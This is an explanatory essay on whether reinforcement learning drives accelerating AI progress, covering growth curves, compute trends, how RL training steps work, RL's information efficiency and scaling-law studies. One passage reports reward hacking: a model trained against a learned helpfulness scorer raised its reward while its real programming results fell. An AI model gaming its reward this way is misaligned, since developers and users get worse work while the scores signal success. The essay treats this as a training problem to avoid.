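# Reinforcement Learning, the Pace of AI Progress and the Time Society Has to Adapt

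## What is being claimed, and what would count as acceleration or a pause?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since about 2024 the companies that build the largest language models have relied on it heavily, and two claims about the pace of AI have emerged alongside their spending. The first is that using more computing power for RL produces general ability, useful across many kinds of work, and that this ability is rising at an increasing rate. The second is that society can no longer rely on having the time that people, firms and laws had to adjust in earlier transitions, when research stalled or a working invention spread slowly.

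Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for versions of both claims. In early 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI is advancing much faster than earlier technological revolutions did, across a wider range of mental work, and that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". He has inside knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest in it.

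Whether AI progress is accelerating is a separate question from whether society has time to adapt. AI could improve at a steady rate and still outpace a legislature that needs several years to pass a law. Amodei worries about this mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI's abilities could also accelerate while most employers take a decade to use them.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in hours of use of specialised chips (GPUs). Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. RL comes afterwards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Benchmarks are poor measures of long-run progress, because models soon score close to 100% and researchers have to write a harder test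 whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes an alternative from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In principle the scale could apply to any kind of task, but METR's tasks come mostly from software work and have clear success criteria.

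### Growth, exponential growth and acceleration

A quantity grows if it is larger this year than last. It grows exponentially if its doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponentially if its doubling time keeps shrinking. In everyday speech, people use "exponential" for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

Take a quantity that doubles every 7 months. It goes through 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, and 2 to the power 1.7 is about 3.3, so it multiplies by 3.3 each year. A quantity that doubles every 4 months goes through three doublings a year and multiplies by 8. Starting both at 1:

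| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 3.3 | 10.8 | 35 |
| 4 months throughout | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 7 months for two years, then 4 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 86 |

The second row reaches far larger numbers than the first, but neither accelerates in the sense that matters here, because each grows exponentially at a constant rate. Only the bottom row accelerates, and it does so once, at the end of the second year.

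Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on an earlier trend, and concludes that the rate of improvement "is accelerating". These two doubling times support the claim that progress has accelerated, but showing that it is still accelerating would require a third, even shorter one.

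The size of such a shift depends on how it is measured. Comparing the yearly growth factors, 8 against 3.3, suggests that progress became 2.4 times as fast. Comparing doublings per year, 3 against 1.7, gives 1.75 times. People quote both figures, but the second is better for a quantity that multiplies, because it compares rates on a logarithmic scale, where each was constant.

A threshold also needs a baseline. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets the threshold at overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI's own contribution plausibly the cause rather than, say, a faster build-up of compute. METR attempted a similar comparison in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted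 from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values below and above two, the estimate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, though Cotra thinks it has.

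Deceleration is just as easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from an AI research institute, puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth slowed sharply, but on that trend the computing power sold still rose every quarter.

The most extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. Suppose the first doubling takes 8 months, the next 4, the next 2, and so on. The doubling times add up to 16 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe how AI could in principle produce such a curve by speeding up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. They add that in finite systems, frictions typically slow growth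 long before that point, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

These shapes are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to data from earlier models and checking its predictions against later ones. On the measures that showed a speed-up, several curves steeper than a straight line predicted almost equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The data available in 2026 would look much the same whether progress had jumped once to a faster steady pace or was still accelerating, though the two imply very different capabilities in 2028.

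### The choice of scale

Whether progress accelerates also depends on what one plots, and raw test scores are the most misleading measure. In the statistical model that Epoch AI used to combine mathematics benchmarks, an AI model's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. If a is 1 and ability rises by one unit every six months, starting three units below the question's difficulty, the expected scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who saw only the first four scores would report that progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last four would report that it was slowing, even though ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

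Whether task lengths show acceleration depends on how growth is measured and, in Anthropic's figures, on a single estimate. Anthropic gives task lengths for three of its own models: about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The increase was 86 minutes in the first year and 630 in the second, which looks like a sharp acceleration, but the length grew by a factor of about 22 in the first year and 8 in the second, which looks like a slowdown. That slowdown depends on the middle figure. Second Thoughts gives METR's original estimate for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as 50 minutes, which would change the factors to 12.5 and 14.4, a slight acceleration. Three models from one company are too few to support either conclusion, so longer series are needed.

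An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so it is not limited by the ceiling of any single test. But its unit is set by convention. To make its mathematics index comparable with the ECI, Epoch AI scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A straight line on such a scale means steady progress in those units, but the five points from 145 to 150 may not matter as much to an employer or an attacker as the five from 130 to 135.

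When Amodei explained what "the same scaling" meant for RL, he pointed to published results in which performance on mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training, meaning that multiplying training by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and that compute grows fivefold a year. Fivefold is 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the score rises by a constant 7 points a year even though compute grows exponentially. For the score to accelerate, compute would have to grow faster than it used to, each tenfold increase would have to add more points than the last, or something other than compute would have to contribute a growing share.

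Adding more steady inputs does not change this, because multiplying steady exponentials gives a steeper but still steady exponential. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They conclude that the resulting capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between, and that only self-improvement could make them grow faster than exponentially.

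In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the stronger claim that the scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Taken literally, this contradicts the log-linear scaling of test scores. The two can both hold if they refer to different scales. For instance, if every extra ten points on a test goes with a fivefold increase in the length of job a model can finish, job length grows exponentially as scores rise linearly. But that link between scores and job length is a separate empirical claim, which the scaling result for test scores does not establish.

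### "AI and compute" and its 3.4-month doubling

The belief that progress follows compute is older than today's language models. Amodei told Patel that he wrote it down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis." The hypothesis is that clever methods matter much less than a few ingredients, including compute, large and varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Predicting text and maximizing an RL reward are both such objectives.

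OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years under Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips. Compute in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold over that period, while doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. The paper's chart began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in under a week on two consumer graphics cards. The system that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by RL from games against itself.

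OpenAI estimated the compute used in a training run by counting the operations where the details were public. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips, their speed and the days of training by an assumed utilisation of about a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans five orders of magnitude.

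The analysis measured compute, which is an input, and its appendix gives a good reason not to treat compute as progress. OpenAI listed recent results there that had needed little compute, including *Attention is all you need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underneath current language models. That paper's result took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

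Cost was the obvious limit. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Spending that starts at $5 million and grows tenfold a year would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years if chips got no cheaper. Within two months, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this pace would quickly become unaffordable.

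Growth in training compute later slowed, or perhaps had never quite reached a doubling every 3.4 months. That trend line ended on two exceptional RL systems. AlphaGo Master used over twenty times the compute of anything before it, AlphaGo Zero used double that, and no known run passed AlphaGo Zero until language models did in 2021. From 2012 to early 2022, the doubling time was about 5.7 months. Epoch AI now gives 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020, or fivefold growth a year, and Genewein and colleagues use about fourfold a year for the largest runs of the past decade, which is a doubling every six months. These estimates cover different sets of models, so the differences among them mean little. But none is close to 3.4 months, and none suggests that the growth rate of training compute has increased since 2018.

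### Three kinds of pause

OpenAI later extended its chart back to 1959 and found that the compute researchers used to train models had doubled about every two years. This complicates the usual history of the field as a series of booms and "AI winters", periods when money and interest dried up, because the winters had little effect on compute. A pause in one thing, such as funding, need not be a pause in another, and in the present debate "pause" can mean at least three things.

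A research pause is a period in which AI capabilities stop improving, or improve much more slowly. Anthropic suggests one could happen if returns to scale diminish, if more compute and data cannot produce good research judgement, or if chip factories and power grids fail to keep up. The company considers a pause unlikely, but says it would give governments and societies the most time to adapt of any future it describes. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stay at their mid-2026 level.

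An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first working form and its wide use. It can be long even when research moves quickly. Amodei said that a large company adopts a new tool many months later than a start-up does because it has to take the tool through its legal department, change security permissions and set it up for everyone. He described one fast exponential for capability and another, downstream, for its spread through the economy. Patel doubted that the lag explains much. He argued that AI systems should be easier to bring into a firm than new staff are, and that people blame slow diffusion when the model cannot do the job. If he is right, some of the apparent adoption lag is due to missing ability and would disappear once a better model arrived.

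A deliberate slowdown is a reduction in the pace of AI development that developers or governments choose or impose, so a call for a slowdown does not count as one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei urged the industry on 12 September 2026 to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, when METR was partway through the assessment that found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

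Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. Most Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. That long transition shows how slowly machines can take over work and workers can move to other jobs, but it has no bearing on whether AI research will stall. A past stall in research gives no reason to expect that firms will be slow to adopt a system that already works. Neither is evidence that rival companies and governments can agree to hold back.

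## How does reinforcement learning turn compute into ability?

Whether more RL compute produces general ability depends partly on how a training run uses that compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of this. It describes two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to do this through RL alone, with no human-written reasoning to imitate.

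### One training step

Each step begins with 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts each question 16 times, so each step produces 512 complete attempts, called rollouts. For most of the run, a rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The model picks each token partly at random, according to learned probabilities, so its attempts at the same question differ and often end in different answers.

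A program then scores every rollout. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it compiles the code and runs it on test cases. Scores computed this way are called verifiable rewards. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge these tasks, because a model under long training tends to find answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with a network it used elsewhere to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

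A correct answer means little if the model always gets that question right, and a great deal if it almost never does. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This version of the standard deviation divides by eight rather than seven, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out for the same algorithm.)

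The last part of the step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The update makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is crude, because a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the insight that solved the problem, and such errors average out only over many rollouts. To keep any single update from changing the model too much, the algorithm caps how much the change in a token's probability can count and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. The slightly changed model then tries the next questions. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

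Over that run, R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt to solving 77.9%. AIME is an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The model's answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the gain therefore came from longer reasoning, which requires more inference compute, the compute used each time someone runs the model.

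The advantages depend heavily on how often the model succeeds:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to answer that question from the compute spent on it. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

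The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, because their scores vary least. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek dropped the division and subtracted only the mean, which in the example above would give +0.75 and −0.25.

### Starting from scratch and starting from language

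If a model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce. A network with random weights would write gibberish in all 16 of 16 attempts at a contest problem. DeepSeek avoided this by starting from a pretrained model that solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. At that success rate, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds, though the true chance varies a lot from problem to problem.

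Earlier RL systems could start from nothing because they learned to play games. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so one side can win even when both play badly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the same design learned Go, chess and shogi, and that in chess and shogi it beat programs built on decades of game-specific rules. Each game still needed its own trained network, since one trained on chess could not play Go well. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, was also a specialist, even though it was trained with a very large amount of compute.

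OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) applied RL to models already pretrained on a large part of what people have written. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pretraining data for R1's base model at 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining had already taught the model basics such as what a prime number is and how to write a loop, so RL had to make it use what it had learned more reliably, over longer chains of reasoning. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1.

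However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To produce the more broadly capable R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a round of training on about 800,000 selected answers, and a second stage of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether skills gained by RL carry over to tasks outside the training set is a separate empirical question.

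### Where the compute goes

Scoring takes almost no time when a simple program does it. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two fairly small models that reason in Cantonese, reports about 11 seconds of scoring across 150 training steps. Generating the rollouts usually takes most of the time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) timed two set-ups in which generation took 134 and 100 seconds per step, while updating the weights took about 31 seconds in both. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) collected earlier measurements of generation's share of step time, which range from roughly 70% to over 90% and are highest in runs with long outputs.

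The share of training time spent generating output depends mostly on how long the output is. In the first stage of training the Cantonese models, which used short answers, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second stage, which used long reasoning, it took 81% and 87%.

Generation is slow because a model writes its tokens one after another. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and a growing record of the text so far from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the speed of this memory limits generation speed more than the speed of arithmetic does. Updating the weights is faster because the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process all its tokens together. Chips can generate many rollouts at once, but in the simplest arrangement the update can't start until the slowest one finishes. Rollouts from the larger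 Cantonese model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

These shares measure time on the chips, which is what developers pay for. Shares of arithmetic operations would be different. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns once from every token it generates, most of the arithmetic goes to learning, even when most of the GPU-hours go to generation. Estimates of RL compute for the same run can therefore differ depending on whether they count FLOP or GPU-hours.

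The split also limits how much software can speed up RL. In one technique, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model checks them. This made generation 1.54 and 1.77 times as fast in the two timed set-ups, with no visible loss of accuracy. Whole steps became only 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before.

### How much a rollout teaches

All that generation produces very little feedback. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the university's AI Governance Initiative.

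In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, so that is the most the model can learn from each token. The amount falls as the model gets better at predicting tokens. It is about 11 bits for a model that uses only how common each token is, and about 3 for one that also uses the preceding text. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical for most of pretraining.

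In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per rollout, and only when success and failure are equally likely. In the earlier example, with a success rate of one in four, each rollout provides about 0.81 bits, so the eight together provide 6.5. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model generates 80,000 tokens to get those 6.5 bits. The same number of tokens in pretraining would provide about 240,000 bits, or 37,000 times as many. With rollouts of a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for the hardest tasks AI agents could do in 2025, pretraining would provide more than a million times as many bits per token. Overall, he estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining, and he expects the gap to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

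DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Ord's range. At 3 bits per token, its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens offered about 44 trillion bits over 2.66 million GPU-hours. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts offered at most 5.3 million bits about whether answers were correct, over 101,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore offered about 300,000 times as much information per GPU-hour, which is well within the range.

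Yet 5.3 million bits is less than 0.7 megabytes, smaller than many photographs, and with it R1-Zero went from solving about one AIME problem in six to more than three in four. Ord acknowledges that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much a given amount of RL improves a model on the tasks it trains on.

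Ord draws a narrower conclusion from it. He hypothesizes that so little information can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but can't make it able in thousands of subjects as pretraining did. The R1-Zero result doesn't refute this, since mathematics was one of the subjects DeepSeek trained on.

Developers can also get more out of each rollout. Partial credit is one way, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists by RL in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single general model write its own rollouts and trained it to match, at every token, the relevant specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This restores a signal at every token, and DeepSeek used it in place of the final stage of RL on mixed tasks. But the technique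 can only pass on what the specialists have learned, and DeepSeek still had to train them by RL, with one score per rollout.

### How large RL has become

When DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, RL was a minor finishing step. The company reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining and 5,000, or about 0.2% as much, of post-training, which includes RL and all other training after pretraining. R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for preparing data, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and attributed the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to spending too little on post-training. These are all DeepSeek's own figures, and the last covers all post-training, not just RL.

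The American companies made larger claims but disclosed less detail. OpenAI said it had trained o3, released in April 2025, with about ten times the compute of o1, released the year before. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Outsiders cannot check either claim. If both are accurate, the share of compute going to RL rose from a few per cent to about half at one leading developer within about a year. But pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

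Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Google DeepMind and Meta, saw the same shift in its orders. More than half of its training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter even six months ago", according to Chetan Rane, who runs its products for agents and RL and spoke to Kantrowitz (2026) for *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Rane's estimate covers one supplier's workload rather than compute, and Scale AI profits from demand for RL, but it suggests that developers were buying many more tasks to train on.

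Compute is useless for RL without tasks that the model sometimes gets right. For V3.2, DeepSeek built over 1,800 environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act and a program can check the result. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributed essentially all of that model's gains in post-training to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm. This is again the company's own account, but DeepSeek had little reason to play down its own inventions.

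The rise in RL's share can speed up progress temporarily, because RL compute grows faster than total training compute while the share is rising. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, about the rate that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and RL's share rises from 5% to 50% in one year. RL compute then grows fiftyfold. The next year, if the share stays at 50%, RL compute grows only fivefold. Even if the share rose to 100%, leaving nothing for pretraining, that would add only one more doubling.

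## How much does a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute buy?

Developers scale RL compute by multiples, so the useful measure of its effect is the gain from each tenfold increase. That gain depends on how far training has progressed. Early in a run, a tenfold increase can take a language model from failing most problems to solving nearly all those it will ever solve, while another tenfold increase later in the same run may add almost nothing.

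### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

The most thorough public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who worked mostly at Meta and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The score was the share of attempts that succeeded. After a short initial phase, which they left out of the fit, it followed this curve:

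R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the score at that point. R0 is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A. B sets how steep the curve is. With a larger B, the same gain takes fewer tenfold increases in compute.

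For illustration, suppose that a model starts at 0.2, has a ceiling of 0.8 and reaches the midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.745 | 0.794 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

With B = 1, the first two tenfold increases add about 25 percentage points each and the third adds 5. With B = 2, the first two add 29 points each and the third adds less than one. In both cases, the third increase takes 900,000 GPU-hours, nine times as much as all the training before it.

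The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to real runs show how much the answer depends on the set-up. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two follow from putting their fitted values into the formula:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by 10,000 GPU-hours | Share by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 93% | 99.9% |
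| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 46% | 98% |
| Longer rollouts | 64.5% | 11,272 | 44% | 98% |
| Larger base model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 80% | 99.5% |

Increasing compute from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours produces about half of the total gain in the run with larger batches, but only 7% with standard settings. Khatri and colleagues took only the larger-batch run to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the other figures in the last column are extrapolations. A further tenfold increase would add about 2% of the total gain even in the larger-batch run.

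### What raises the ceiling

Once a training run has flattened, raising its ceiling helps more than adding compute. The table shows three ways to raise it. Larger batches and longer rollouts each raised the ceiling by about 3.5 points, but needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. Both did worse than the standard run at first and overtook it later, so a developer comparing them on a small budget would have picked the standard run, which had the lower ceiling. The larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had the highest ceiling. It outperformed the small model with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that what RL can achieve depends partly on the base model.

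Some details of the algorithm also affected the ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. This helped because the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the weights calculate token probabilities slightly differently, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Replacing the formula that turns advantages into weight updates also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

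Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included the order of the training problems, how to average over tokens and rollouts, and whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation, the step that DeepSeek later dropped. Sending each weight update to the rollout chips as soon as it was ready mainly reduced the time that chips sat idle.

These effects don't add up. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe, they reversed each choice in turn and trained again for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all stayed within 2 points of one another, about the same as the variation between repeats of the same run. The precision fix, which added 9 points in the weaker recipe, made little difference to the small model in the final one. It was useful there partly as protection against breakdown at scale, which tended to happen with weaker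 recipes. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and after that more compute could make the model worse.

### How far ahead the curve can predict

It is easy to fit a curve to a finished run, so a better test is whether the curve predicts later results. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours. The new scores stayed close to the curve. A power law, the kind of curve researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same early data. The choice of curve therefore determined whether the early results suggested that the model would eventually solve every problem or level off at about two thirds of them.

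However, the test covered only a doubling of compute, and the fitted curve had already completed 93% of its rise by 50,000 GPU-hours. The test showed that the S-curve could be used to predict where a run would level off after most of the gain had been made. Predicting that level from the steep part of the curve is harder, but companies would need to do so when deciding whether to pay for a much larger run.

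The log-linear law that Amodei had in mind when he compared RL with pretraining is simpler:

R(C) = R0 + g × log10(C / C0)

Here R0 is the score at a reference amount of compute, C0, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The two laws are almost impossible to tell apart in the middle of an S-curve. In the example with B = 1, a straight line through the first two scores predicts the third almost exactly. But at a million GPU-hours the line predicts 0.99, while the S-curve gives 0.794, and after one more tenfold increase the line exceeds 100%.

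Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both laws to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained only on mathematics problems and the other on mathematics and some coding problems. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200. Both laws fitted very well up to step 200. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

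Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests and for averages over many tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning. This was harder than what Khatri and colleagues attempted, because their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A developer may be able to forecast how RL will improve a model on problems like those it trained on, but not how useful the model will be on other tasks.

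Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work. Each law is a good approximation over a limited range of training. So a straight line on a logarithmic chart, like the one Meta published in April 2026 for the training scores of its Muse Spark model, shows that scores had not yet levelled off within the range plotted, but not how many more tenfold increases in compute would keep raising them.

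### The same question in games

A language model begins RL with knowledge from pretraining, which makes it hard to isolate what RL compute contributes. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. They also tested their performance law's predictions at ten and a hundred times the largest compute budget used to fit it.

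Average game scores didn't follow a simple law. In Craftax, they didn't fit a straight line even within the range used for fitting, because the points a game awards don't necessarily reflect how much a player has learned. The researchers therefore compared trained agents in pairs on the same set of levels, counting the higher score on each level as a win. They used the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

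On this scale, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute would beat its predecessor on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax.

With ten times the compute, the predictions were about 40 points too high in one game and about 40 too low in the other. With a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both. The last tenfold increase added only about 200 points in Starpilot and 100 in Craftax, so the trend may have been starting to flatten. The gains may also have been small because the team tried only one model size at the largest budget, after comparing several at the smaller ones.

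The Craftax results also give a reason to be cautious about smooth scaling curves. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. During that switch, a smaller network briefly did better than a larger one given the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a reliable scaling law. Elo ratings show only how agents compare with one another, so a steady gain of 241 points per tenfold increase need not mean steady progress on anything a user would care about.

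### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

The most widely discussed estimate for leading commercial models comes from Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. It uses two of OpenAI's published charts to compare putting compute into more RL during training with putting it into a longer chain of reasoning each time someone uses the model.

OpenAI released the first chart with o1. Its two panels show how accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, changes as inference compute and RL compute each grow about a hundredfold. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with inference compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase, and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The same improvement therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Ord concluded that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase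 in RL compute.

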